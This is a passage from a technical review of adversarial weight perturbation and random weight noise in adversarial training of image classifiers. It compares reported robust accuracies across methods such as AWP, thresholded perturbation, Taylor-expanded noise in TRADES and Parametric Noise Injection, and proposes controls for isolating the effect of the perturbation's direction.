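| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15 | 72.69 | 65.93 | 72.08 |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ bound, AWP raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points at the best checkpoint and 10.3 at the last. Early stopping would have recovered most of the 10.3 points, so the 2.6-point gain is the one random noise would have to match. Clean accuracy fell from 85.57% to 82.00% at the best checkpoint, though it rose on SVHN.

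Wu and colleagues report the same 55.39% for γ = 0.01 in one experiment and for γ = 0.005 in another. Both values are in the range where AWP helps, so the mismatch hardly affects the comparison with noise.

On a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10 with γ = 0.005, AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04%. This gain of 1.44 points was smaller than the 2.04 points measured under PGD-20. AWP helped more with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predicting differently on their attacked copies. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 53.08% to 56.17% and also slightly improved clean accuracy.

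For these larger networks, the "best" figure is the highest accuracy that any checkpoint reached on the test images, with the checkpoint chosen separately for each attack. Choosing checkpoints on the test set slightly inflates every method's accuracy. It would be fairer to hold back some training images and choose the checkpoint on those.

### Weak points in the random-noise runs

The evidence for AWP over plain adversarial training covers several datasets, attacks and networks, with five runs for each figure, while the evidence for AWP over random noise comes from one network, one dataset and one attack, PGD-20. Wu and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for noise and don't give a number of runs for the sweep. Their supplement tabulates five-run averages for four other ways of reducing overfitting, but not for noise.

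In that table, Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, left the best checkpoint unchanged at 52.78% but raised the last from 44.44% to 50.37%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, had a similar effect. Random noise might also reduce robust overfitting without improving the best checkpoint. The sweep could have missed this because it gives only one test accuracy for each size, which can't show changes in both the best and last checkpoints.

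Wu and colleagues also describe no noise sizes between 0.3, which did almost nothing, and 0.6, which did harm. If noise has a useful range, it probably lies in this gap, where the surface starts to flatten and the network can still fit most of its data. The gap spans only a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten for AWP's useful range, so a sweep covering four orders of magnitude could miss it. "Almost no gain" could also mean a small gain, and even half a point would matter for a method that needs no ascent step.

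The order of the steps puts large noise at a further disadvantage. In the draft, the algorithm adds the noise only after attacking the inputs, as it does with AWP's much shorter shift, and the published paper describes no other procedure. Noise half as long as the weights may change the network so much that the earlier attack is less effective against it. The network would then train on weaker adversarial inputs, which alone would reduce robustness. This could explain some of the decline from γ = 0.6.

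Wu and colleagues tried one method that adds noise before attacking the inputs, Parametric Noise Injection, which learns how much noise each layer receives. It reached only 42.73% in the draft's test. The method also keeps its noise on at test time, so Wu and colleagues attacked it with gradients averaged over several noise draws to keep the randomness from hiding the gradient. The result doesn't settle the matter, because the proper comparison would be a network trained with noise but tested without it.

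Wu and colleagues replaced AWP's shift with a Gaussian sample, which means one draw per batch, and they mention no schedule for changing its size during training. At a large size, a single draw makes the gradient erratic. To first order, the gradient at w + u is g + Hu, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian at w. The term Hu averages to zero over many batches but can be much larger than g on any single one. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when training on clean images. Random noise had to be much larger than adversarial perturbation, and this size caused convergence problems, which they eased by mixing in the loss at the unperturbed weights. Wu and colleagues did not do this, so part of the training collapse may be due to their recipe and could be fixed with a better one.

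Batch normalization raises another doubt. During training, a network that uses it keeps running averages of its layers' outputs, which it then uses to standardize those outputs at test time. If the training code collects these averages while the noise is in place, they won't match the outputs of the noise-free weights used at test time. Noise of relative size γ multiplies the variance of a layer's outputs by roughly 1 + γ², provided the layer responds to its inputs about as strongly as random weights would. This factor is 1.09 at γ = 0.3, 1.36 at 0.6 and 2 at 1, so the distortion would become serious at about the noise sizes where accuracy fell. The paper doesn't describe the code in enough detail to tell whether this affected the experiment.

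Two of the paper's own plots also seem inconsistent. The supplement maps the robust loss of a plainly trained PreAct ResNet-18 over a plane spanned by two random directions, with each filter scaled as before. At epoch 200, the loss rises by more than 9 within the plotted square, whose corners are at a relative size of about 1.4. In the comparison with AWP, the rise caused by noise of size 1 fits on a loss axis that ends near 2.5. Batch normalization could again be responsible, because noise affects a network much less when it standardizes each layer on the current batch than when it relies on stored averages. Either way, the harm done by noise of a given γ depends on a setting that Wu and colleagues don't specify, so the figure of "more than 200 times" deserves some caution.

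None of the four reviewers of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* asked about the noise runs. They mostly wanted a theoretical justification, and two of them worried about how much computation the method required.

Extra seeds are unlikely to reverse the result, because AWP's gain is several times the usual variation between runs. Evaluating with AutoAttack could shrink the gap between the methods, but it would have to lower AWP's score considerably more than the noise method's to close it. The order of attack and noise, the single draw and the running averages are more serious concerns, because all three put the noise method at a greater disadvantage as the noise grows, and noise has to be large to have any effect. The sweep is convincing evidence that ordinary Gaussian noise can't replace AWP when used at the same point in the algorithm, but weaker evidence that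 no random noise could.

### Controls that would isolate the direction

The most informative way to test whether direction matters is to compare random and adversarial weight perturbations that raise the loss equally. Every few hundred steps, the experimenter would measure how much AWP raises the robust loss on a set of batches, then tune the random noise until it raises the loss by the same amount on average. If the two methods then gave equally robust networks, the direction would matter only as an efficient way of raising the loss. If AWP still gave more robust networks, the direction would have some further value.

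Matching the rise in loss from AWP at γ = 0.005 with random noise looks impossible, because the noise would need a size above 1, where training fails. A weaker version of AWP is a better target. By the small-shift formulas, the rise in loss is roughly proportional to γ for AWP and to γ² for random noise. Reducing AWP's γ from 0.005 to 0.001 would therefore divide its rise in loss by about five and the size of the matching noise by about √5. If the noise size that matches AWP at 0.005 is above 1, the size that matches AWP at 0.001 would be above about 0.45, possibly in the gap between 0.3 and 0.6. AWP at 0.001 already improves robust accuracy. The formulas are too crude at such sizes to replace the tuning, but they can guide it.

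The rise in loss should be measured both on the batch used to compute the AWP shift and on fresh images. The shift is computed to harm that particular batch, so part of the damage may not carry over to other images, whereas random noise isn't fitted to any batch. Matching the noise to AWP on the attacked batch would therefore give a different noise size from matching it on fresh images, and the difference would show how much of AWP's effect is specific to the batch. A related control would apply the AWP shift computed on each batch to the next one. If that worked as well as the usual AWP, the benefit would come from directions that are steep for the whole dataset.

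Another control is to flip the sign of each entry of the AWP shift v at random. Each layer's shift keeps its length, and the weights that changed most still change most, but the shift no longer points in the direction that increases the loss. At γ = 0.005, the scrambled shift would probably do as little as Gaussian noise, so this control needs its own search over sizes. If a larger scrambled shift did better than Gaussian noise, some of AWP's advantage would come from which weights it disturbs rather than the direction in which it pushes them.

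To deal with the erratic gradients, one can draw noise in opposite pairs. The gradients at w + u and w − u are approximately

$$g+Hu+\tfrac12\nabla(u^\top Hu)\quad\text{and}\quad g-Hu+\tfrac12\nabla(u^\top Hu).$$

Averaging the paired gradients cancels Hu and keeps the last term, which penalizes curvature. With the attacked inputs held fixed, this takes two passes after the input attack, the same number as AWP. If paired noise trained well at sizes where single draws fail, the collapse in the sweep would be due to poor gradient estimates. If paired noise also failed, the expected loss under such large noise would itself be a poor objective.

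Each of these tests should run twice for both AWP and noise, once with the input attack on the clean weights and once with it on the shifted weights. Before each evaluation, the experimenter would remove the perturbation and recompute the batch-normalization averages. They would choose the perturbation size and checkpoint using held-out training images, and run AutoAttack on the test images only at the end. The whole program takes a lot of compute, but most of it fits on a network as small as the PreAct ResNet-18, and there are few noise sizes to try.

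### Plain noise in later papers

Few later papers on adversarial training seem to include plain Gaussian weight noise as a baseline. They more often compare new methods with AWP and with adversarial training that does not perturb the weights.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) perturbs weights only for attacked inputs whose loss is below a threshold. Its ablation compares no perturbation, AWP and the new method, with all other settings equal. It does not test whether random weight shifts on the same low-loss inputs would be enough.

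This method is abbreviated RWP, which is also the usual abbreviation for random weight perturbation, so noise baselines can look more common than they are. Jiang and Chiang (2024), in *Geometry-Aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, compare their own method with "RWP" and call it the state of the art in weight perturbation. RWP here is the thresholded method, which is adversarial, but a reader who took the abbreviation in its older sense would conclude that random noise had overtaken AWP.

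Some work uses random weights in adversarial training for other purposes. Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights in TRADES and approximate its effect with a Taylor expansion, so their results reflect both the noise and the approximation. *S2O* (2026) uses random weights to derive a bound on robust error. Earlier bounds of this kind usually assumed independent noise of equal size on every weight, while the S2O bound allows correlations between weights and depends on the determinant and spectral norm of their correlation matrix. The bound doesn't provide the missing comparison between AWP and well-tuned noise.

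## Experiments that restrict the weight adversary

Replacing the gradient with noise is the most drastic way to weaken the weight adversary. Milder restrictions keep the gradient but limit, for example, the number of ascent steps, the images whose loss the perturbation should raise, or the layers it may change. If AWP worked only because its perturbation is close to the worst case, such restrictions should reduce robustness.

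### The number of ascent steps

In the ablation by Wu and colleagues, AWP did about as well with one ascent step as with five or ten. The size bound was the same throughout, so extra steps could change the direction of the weight perturbation but not make it larger.

Perhaps the loss is so close to linear at these small perturbation sizes that one step already gets near the maximum, or perhaps later steps find a higher loss but training doesn't benefit from it. Wu and colleagues compare the resulting accuracies but not the losses that each search reached, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, one gradient step gives practically all the benefit that AWP gets from its direction.

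### The size of the perturbation

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Chaojian Yu and colleagues studied restrictions on the adversary in more detail. They first trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without AWP and with AWP at sizes γ/8, γ/4, γ/2, γ, 2γ, 4γ and 8γ. If γ was 0.01, the value they use elsewhere for plain adversarial training, the sizes ranged from 0.00125 to 0.08. Small perturbations made the best checkpoint somewhat better, and large ones made it considerably worse.

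They conclude that resistance to weight changes doesn't by itself make a network resist input attacks. They believe that a network under large weight perturbations uses capacity to withstand them, and that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

In their own runs, AWP's gain at the best checkpoint is about a third of its gain at the last one, and early stopping can't account for this remaining gain. Suppressing overfitting could explain it too, because a network that doesn't overfit can keep improving after plain adversarial training peaks. The claim about capacity is more speculative, because the sweep shows only that large perturbations hurt.

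### Perturbing for low-loss images only

The next experiment restricted which images determine the direction of the shift. The cross-entropy loss on an image is −log p, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. A loss of 0.5 means a probability of 61%, a loss of 1 means 37%, and guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

Yu and colleagues grouped the attacked images by loss and computed the weight perturbation from one group at a time. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* plots results for loss ranges of width 1 between 0 and 5 and for wider ranges starting at 0. Computing the perturbation from low-loss images was enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Computing it from high-loss images left the overfitting in place and made the network less robust.

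AWP probably gives the most influence to the wrong images. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to that class. This gradient is therefore nine times as large for an image with p = 10% as for one with p = 90%. Unless other parts of the gradient offset this difference, the images that the network fits worst largely determine AWP's direction.

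The loss-thresholded method leaves those images out of the search. For each batch, it works as follows.

1. Attack the images with PGD-10 at the original weights w, and set v = 0.
2. Compute each image's loss at w + v and select the images whose loss is at most c.
3. If there are none, stop searching. Otherwise, add the gradient of the selected images' loss to v, rescale v to length γ‖w‖, and return to step 2, up to ten times in all.
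4. Compute the gradient of the whole batch's loss at w + v, remove v, and update w.

The threshold c is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 for CIFAR-100. At these losses, the network gives the correct class a probability of 18% and 1.8% respectively, about 1.8 times a uniform guess. "Low loss" therefore includes many images that the network still misclassifies. Early in training, most losses exceed the threshold, so the method perturbs the weights little or not at all.

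The threshold restricts which images the shift targets but not how large the shift is, since a single image below c triggers a full-size shift. The high-loss images also stay in the final gradient, so the network still trains on them at the shifted weights.

The method is plain adversarial training when the threshold c is 0, and AWP when c has no upper limit. As c increased, robust accuracy rose until c = 1.7 and then fell, and a wide range of thresholds beat both methods. At the best checkpoint of a PreAct ResNet-18, PGD-20 accuracy was 52.32% without weight perturbation, 55.54% with AWP and 58.55% with the threshold. At the last checkpoint, the thresholded method still had 58.01%. Its advantage over AWP was smaller on SVHN (61.15% against 59.49%) and negligible on CIFAR-100 (31.17% against 30.89%, with standard deviations of about 0.2).

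Unlike in AWP, extra ascent steps helped here, up to about seven. This is probably because images leave the selected group once their loss passes the threshold, so later steps target only the images still below it. But the number of steps may matter less than this suggests. The companion paper *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for a similar method with a single ascent step and a threshold of 1.5. That method reached 58.48%.

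### The gain under stronger attacks

All of those accuracies are for PGD-20. The published version of *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* also tests a WideResNet-34-10 with AutoAttack and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack. C&W maximizes the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The table gives the best accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
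|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.52 | 55.47 | 54.51 | 52.18 |
| Plain + AWP | 85.67 | 58.57 | 55.78 | 53.63 |
| Plain + thresholded | 86.86 | 62.87 | 56.62 | 54.61 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 56.05 | 53.67 | 52.64 |
| TRADES + AWP | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.92 | 55.32 |
| TRADES + thresholded | 86.14 | 60.45 | 58.07 | 57.20 |

With plain adversarial training, the threshold's advantage over AWP is 4.3 points under PGD-20 but only 0.8 under C&W and 1.0 under AutoAttack. More than three quarters of the advantage disappears under these better attacks. Accuracy is 62.87% under both PGD-20 and PGD-100, so the problem is the loss that PGD maximizes, and running it for longer doesn't help.

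With zₖ for the score of class k, pₖ for its probability and y for the correct class, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x \ell=\sum_{k\ne y}p_k\,\nabla_x(z_k-z_y).$$

This is a weighted mixture of directions toward all the wrong classes. If the network spreads its probability over several of them, PGD pushes toward several at once, although reaching the nearest would be enough. C&W pushes only toward the highest-scoring wrong class. Thresholded training encourages spread-out predictions because it shifts the weights to make the network less confident on images it already fits. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on training data after 200 epochs. Spread-out predictions are a plausible explanation for the gap between the attacks, though neither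 paper tests this directly.

In a far worse case from the companion paper, Yu and colleagues scaled up the loss of every low-loss image to the threshold instead of perturbing the weights. PGD-20 accuracy on a PreAct ResNet-18 rose from 52.29% to 56.90%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.99% to 28.12%. Changing how training treats low-loss images can evidently raise PGD accuracy by several points while making the network much less robust.

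The thresholded weight perturbation still improves on AWP under AutoAttack, but the gain is smaller. With TRADES, however, its advantage over AWP is larger under AutoAttack (1.9 points) than under PGD-20 (1.25 points), and clean accuracy also improves. A fair estimate of its advantage over AWP on the Wide ResNet is about one to two points. On a PreAct ResNet-18, *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) lists AutoAttack accuracies of 50.09% for AWP and 50.70% for the thresholded method. The 50.70% matches the figure in the companion paper, which used the checkpoint with the highest accuracy at any point in training, whereas the AWP checkpoint was chosen on separate validation images. The true difference may therefore be below 0.6 points.

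### Why random noise doesn't follow

Yu and colleagues conclude that the worst-case perturbation isn't needed if the goal is only to eliminate robust overfitting. Their method still uses gradient ascent to choose the perturbation, so this result doesn't show that random noise is enough. The perturbation has a relative size of 0.01, at which random noise had almost no effect in Wu and colleagues' sweep.

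The thresholded adversary is stronger than AWP on the images it selects. Let g_S be the gradient of those images' loss with respect to the weights. Among all weight shifts of length r, the one along g_S raises their loss the most, by about r‖g_S‖. AWP has to use a shift of the same length to raise the loss on the high-loss images as well. By excluding the high-loss images, Yu and colleagues removed the harmful part of the worst-case perturbation and used the full shift on the selected images.

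The companion paper also tests whether the uphill direction matters. Yu and colleagues subtracted the thresholded shift from the weights instead of adding it, which reversed its direction but kept its length. Robust overfitting continued, and robustness was worse than with no perturbation. For small shifts, training at the uphill weights penalizes steep slopes because it approximately minimizes L_S + r‖g_S‖, where L_S is the loss on the selected images. Training at the downhill weights approximately minimizes L_S − r‖g_S‖, which rewards steep slopes. Random noise does neither because its slope term averages to zero.

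Choosing the most harmful of many random draws wouldn't make noise effective either. A single gradient computation gives the gradient direction exactly, whereas picking the best of a thousand draws takes a thousand evaluations of the loss. In a ResNet-18, that draw's component along the gradient would be only about 0.001 of its length.

Averaging the weights over the course of training, which involves no perturbation, is a stronger challenge to the need for worst-case perturbation. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 47.51% to 49.89% at the best checkpoint, close to AWP's 50.09%. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network beat AWP, 25.83% to 25.16%. Averaging did not stop robust overfitting, and by the end of training the averaged network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen to 43.83%, compared with 49.85% for AWP. But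 if the best checkpoint is saved, averaging provides most of AWP's gain on these networks without a weight adversary.

### Choosing the layers in single-step training

Experiments that restrict which layers the weight adversary can perturb have mainly used single-step adversarial training, which replaces PGD-10 with one gradient step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This saves time but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops almost to zero within a few iterations while the network still withstands the one-step attack. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual.

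*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16/255, twice the usual one. Lin and colleagues added random noise to one layer at a time and measured the change in loss. The early layers were the least sensitive before catastrophic overfitting, but their sensitivity rose first and ended up the highest. After catastrophic overfitting, deleting the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 points, while deleting small weights changed little. Lin and colleagues infer that large early weights provide "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust. The same deletion raised PGD accuracy only to 2.65%, so it disrupted the shortcuts but restored little robustness.

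Their method perturbs early layers more than late ones. In a network with L layers, the relative size for layer l is

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\Big(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\Big)^{0.3}\right).$$

With 18 layers, the first layer gets the full size β, the second about a third of it, and the last about half a percent. A more basic difference from AWP is that the method never subtracts the perturbation, so the shifts accumulate in the weights.

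Lin and colleagues tuned β separately for each variant and averaged three runs. The table gives accuracies (%) at 16/255.

| Weight perturbation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.67 | 0.00 |
| AWP | 88.47 | 0.00 |
| AWP, shifts kept in the weights | 30.00 | 12.53 |
| Layer-aware, along the gradient | 64.83 | 15.69 |
| Layer-aware, random | 53.87 | 11.22 |

Random noise prevents the collapse here, while ordinary AWP does not and scores 0%. Keeping the weight shifts raises AWP to 12.53% with no other change, so keeping them evidently matters more than their direction. When each kind of perturbation is used at its best size, the adversarial direction still adds 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 11 points of clean accuracy over random noise.

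This is some of the best evidence in favor of noise, but it tests something different from the PGD-10 experiments. Noise that stays in the weights makes them follow a random walk, whereas ordinary random weight perturbation restores the original weights before each update. Preventing a collapse is also easier than improving a network that trains stably. At 8/255, where the baseline didn't collapse, the gradient-based layer-aware method raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 42.88% to 43.14%, which is within the variation between runs. At 16/255, a method that adds noise to the images and doesn't perturb the weights averaged 18.58%, better than any variant in the table.

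When Lin and colleagues perturbed only the first layer, the network still collapsed. Perturbing all layers equally prevented the collapse but sharply reduced clean accuracy.

### A direction that the training loss misses

The loss that AWP maximizes may be why it fails in single-step training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

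Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the running average to the current weights, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along each line. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its PGD-10 accuracy.

Pan doesn't test any weight perturbation, but the measurement suggests why AWP could miss this direction. AWP follows the slope of the training loss, and that loss hardly changes along the line where robustness disappears. Random noise would miss it too, as it misses almost any single direction. Computing the ascent step from images attacked with PGD-10 might find the direction, even if the weight update still used FGSM. Ordinary adversarial training already uses PGD-10 images, so its training loss is much closer to the true robust loss and AWP should be less likely to miss such directions.

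Pan's measurements seem to disagree with Lin and colleagues about where the damage lies, but both results could be right. In Pan's measurements, the eight weight tensors (blocks of weights, here convolutions) that changed most were all in the last two of the network's four stages and accounted for 58% of the squared length of the change. But those stages hold more than nine tenths of a ResNet-18's weights, so an evenly spread change would fall mostly there. Lin and colleagues measured how sensitive each layer was, not how far it had moved, and used a larger attack bound.

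Pan also tried to undo the collapse by restoring the earlier values of the 20% of tensors with the largest squared change. PGD-10 accuracy rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, still far below the 40.9% before the collapse. The damage was therefore spread across much of the network, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that perturbing only the first layer didn't protect the network.

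## Methods that use random weight noise

Plain Gaussian noise helped very little in Wu and colleagues' sweep, but several papers report clear gains over ordinary adversarial training from methods that add random noise to a network's weights. Some of these methods perturb the weights only during training and classify with the clean weights, as AWP does. Others also draw fresh noise each time the network classifies an image, so the network under attack keeps changing. Noise at test time can make an attack fail without improving the weights, so only methods that switch the noise off can be compared directly with AWP.

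### Gaussian noise in TRADES

The best evidence for training-time noise comes from Jin and colleagues, who added it to TRADES. For an image x with attacked copy x′, their version of TRADES minimizes

$$\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)+6\,D\big(f_w(x),f_w(x')\big),$$

where D measures how much the predictions on the two copies differ, and the attack chooses x′ to make D large. Jin and colleagues compute the clean loss at the original weights and put Gaussian noise u on the weights in D. They process each batch as follows.

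1. Draw one u, with a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. Shift each image by a tiny random amount, then take ten PGD steps that increase D on the network with weights w + u.
3. Keep the attacked images and approximate the noisy network's output by a Taylor expansion around w:

$$f_{w+u}(x)\approx f_w(x)+\nabla f_w(x)^\top u+\tfrac12\,u^\top\nabla^2 f_w(x)\,u .$$

4. Update w on the clean loss plus a separate penalty for each term of the expansion. The zeroth-order penalty is D at the clean weights, as in TRADES. The first-order penalty compares the gradient terms of the clean and attacked copies, and the second-order penalty compares their curvature terms.

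The first-order penalty has weight η and the second-order penalty has weight η/2. Jin and colleagues set η to 0.3 when they use the first-order penalty alone and to 0.2 when they use both. To combine the method with AWP, they apply it at the weights AWP has shifted.

If 0.01 is the standard deviation of the noise on every weight, the noise is fairly large. In a layer whose typical weight is 0.05, that is 20% of a typical weight.

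### How the gains compare with AWP's

Jin and colleagues ran their method with and without AWP for a two-by-two comparison. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy (%) with both Taylor penalties. VGG16 is an older, simpler image network, and MobileNetV2 is a small one designed for phones.

| Network and dataset | TRADES | + Taylor | + AWP | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
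| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 30.2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 49.4 |

On the Wide ResNet with CIFAR-10, AWP adds 3.2 points, the Taylor method adds 1.2, and the two together add 4.4, the sum of their separate gains. In the other three rows, the combined gain is slightly larger than the sum. The methods probably improve different things, because if both flattened the loss in the same directions, the combined gain should be smaller than the sum.

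The Taylor method improves clean accuracy more than AWP does. It raises the Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.22% to 62.93% on CIFAR-100. AWP alone adds half a point on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. When the Taylor method is added to AWP, the CIFAR-100 gain is larger, from 60.38% to 64.71%. One likely reason for the difference between the methods is that the noise does not affect the clean loss, whereas AWP shifts the weights for the whole TRADES objective.

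On MobileNetV2, the Taylor method matches AWP, which suggests that perturbing weights in the worst-case direction is not always necessary. On VGG16, the Taylor method gives almost no benefit. Jin and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.4 points over three runs, so the difference between the two networks is probably real, but they do not explain it.

The smaller gains are less certain because of how η was chosen. Jin and colleagues compared test results on a PreAct ResNet-18, where AutoAttack accuracy varied without much pattern. As η rose from 0.05 to 0.4, accuracy with both penalties was 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6%. With the first-order penalty alone, it ranged from 48.2% to 49.7%. For the same kind of network, *S2O*, a later paper from the same group, lists 48.6% for TRADES and 51.7% for TRADES with AWP. The ten settings average about 49.2%, roughly half a point above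 TRADES, and none reaches TRADES with AWP. The Wide ResNet result is more trustworthy because its η was chosen on another network, although the test images were the same.

### Whether the Taylor terms are still noise

A simple case shows what real noise would do in this objective. Suppose the network has one output and D is the squared difference. Let a be the difference between the outputs on the attacked and clean copies, and b the difference between their gradients with respect to the weights. To first order, the noisy outputs differ by a + bᵀu, and averaging over the noise gives

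$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a+b^\top u)^2\big]=a^2+\sigma^2\|b\|^2 .$$

Noise therefore penalizes any difference in how the weights affect the network's output on the clean image and on its attacked copy. With σ = 0.01, this penalty has a coefficient of only 0.0001 relative to that of a².

Jin and colleagues' penalty is related to this one, but it doesn't average over the noise u, and η sets its strength instead of σ². They point out that reducing the first-order term amounts to bringing the two gradients closer together. In an appendix, they construct a loss to do this, which sums the gradient differences in each row of a weight matrix and compares these sums with the network's outputs by cross-entropy. Positive and negative differences in a row can cancel, so a small sum doesn't guarantee a small b.

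The step that separates the Taylor terms is also questionable. Jin and colleagues say that convexity makes the loss of a sum at most the sum of the losses. Squared distance is convex, but (1 + 1)² is 4, which is greater than 1² + 1² = 2. In the simple case above, the first-order term separates because the noise averages to zero, but the second-order term doesn't average to zero and leaves a cross term with a.

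The only random draw that affects the weight update is the one used to attack the images. The rest is a deterministic penalty that needs derivatives with respect to the weights, which training must then differentiate again. The method does not search for the worst-case weight perturbation, so its results show that weight perturbations can improve robustness without such a search. They are much weaker evidence about plain noise, which doesn't need these derivatives.

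Three further runs would help to separate the ingredients:

- TRADES with the noisy attack but no extra penalties
- the extra penalties with an attack on the clean weights
- the noisy attack followed by an ordinary gradient at w + u

Jin and colleagues treat the version without the extra penalties as "almost the same as TRADES" and use TRADES as the baseline, so the noisy attack could account for some of the gain. Neither their experiments nor those of Wu and colleagues include the third run, which is plain random weight perturbation with the noise in place during the attack.

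The form of the penalty may explain why its gains add to AWP's. For small weight shifts, AWP penalizes the slope of the robust loss. The noise in D penalizes the difference between two gradients, which can be zero even when both gradients are large.

### Modelling the noise

In an earlier method from the same group, random weights appear only in the theory. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *S2O* (2026) tightens its bound on robust error and extends the experiments. The bound shrinks when the noise on different weights becomes less correlated, which suggests penalizing the squared entries of the noise's correlation matrix.

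That matrix is far too large to compute, so the method approximates it. It treats the weights near the end of training as Gaussian, with the inverse of the Hessian as their covariance. For one layer, this inverse splits roughly into a factor that depends on the activations entering the layer and another that depends on the curvature of the loss at its outputs. S2O keeps only the activation factor, and only for the last layer. If A is that factor, rescaled to have ones on its diagonal, the penalty is

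$$\alpha\big(\|A_{\text{clean}}\|_F^2+\|A_{\text{attacked}}\|_F^2\big),$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. In practice, the penalty discourages the features entering the last layer from duplicating one another. Training never draws any noise.

*S2O* compares the method with AWP directly. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy (%).

| Network and dataset | TRADES | + S2O | + AWP | + both |
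|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

AWP gains more than twice as much in every row. Adding S2O to AWP usually helps a little, but on the Wide ResNet with CIFAR-10 it lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 points while raising PGD-20 accuracy by 1.5. Similarly, adding S2O with α = 0.3 to plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18 raises PGD-20 accuracy from 52.77% to 54.24% but lowers AutoAttack accuracy from 47.1% to 46.5%. Smaller values of α improve both, by up to 1.4 points under AutoAttack. As with the Taylor method, the idea for S2O came from random noise, but noise is not the source of its gains.

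### Noise that the network learns

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) replaces each weight wᵢ in a layer with wᵢ + αηᵢ, where ηᵢ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. Because the weights average close to zero, α is nearly equal to the relative size γ. Each layer has its own α, which starts at 0.25 and is learned by gradient descent along with the weights. The noise is present during the input attack, the weight update and testing.

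When a ResNet-20 was trained without adversarial inputs, every noise coefficient α fell below 0.01, because noise makes the training images harder to fit. With adversarial inputs, five early layers kept noticeable noise, with α between 0.05 and 0.77, and the rest stayed near zero. Rakin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which more noise strengthens the defence but hurts clean accuracy. If so, training keeps the noise where it disrupts the attack, which may not be where it would flatten the loss.

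When they attacked the noise-free network and then trained with noise, α reached 5.9 in one layer and PGD accuracy was only 18%, compared with 46% when the noise stayed on during the attack. This supports the worry about Wu and colleagues' runs, which also added noise after the attack. But the comparison is loose because their noise had a fixed size, so it could not grow in this way.

Rakin and colleagues also tested the trained networks with the noise switched off. The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under PGD-7 for five of their seven networks.

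| Network | Plain adversarial training | Noise on | Noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1 | 43.5 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1 | 49.1 | 43.8 |

All seven networks beat plain adversarial training with the noise on, but with it off, six do worse and only ResNet-56 does slightly better. Larger networks lose less. Removing the noise raised ResNet-20's clean accuracy from 84.9% to 85.5%, so the problem isn't simply that batch normalization collected its averages under noise. Higher clean accuracy with lower robustness suggests training on weaker attacks, which PGD on a noisy network may well have produced.

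This is evidence against training-time noise, but it comes from a method designed to keep its noise at inference, and Rakin and colleagues did not tune anything for the case where the noise is removed. The networks are also small, with between 0.3 and 4.3 million weights.

### What changes when the noise stays on

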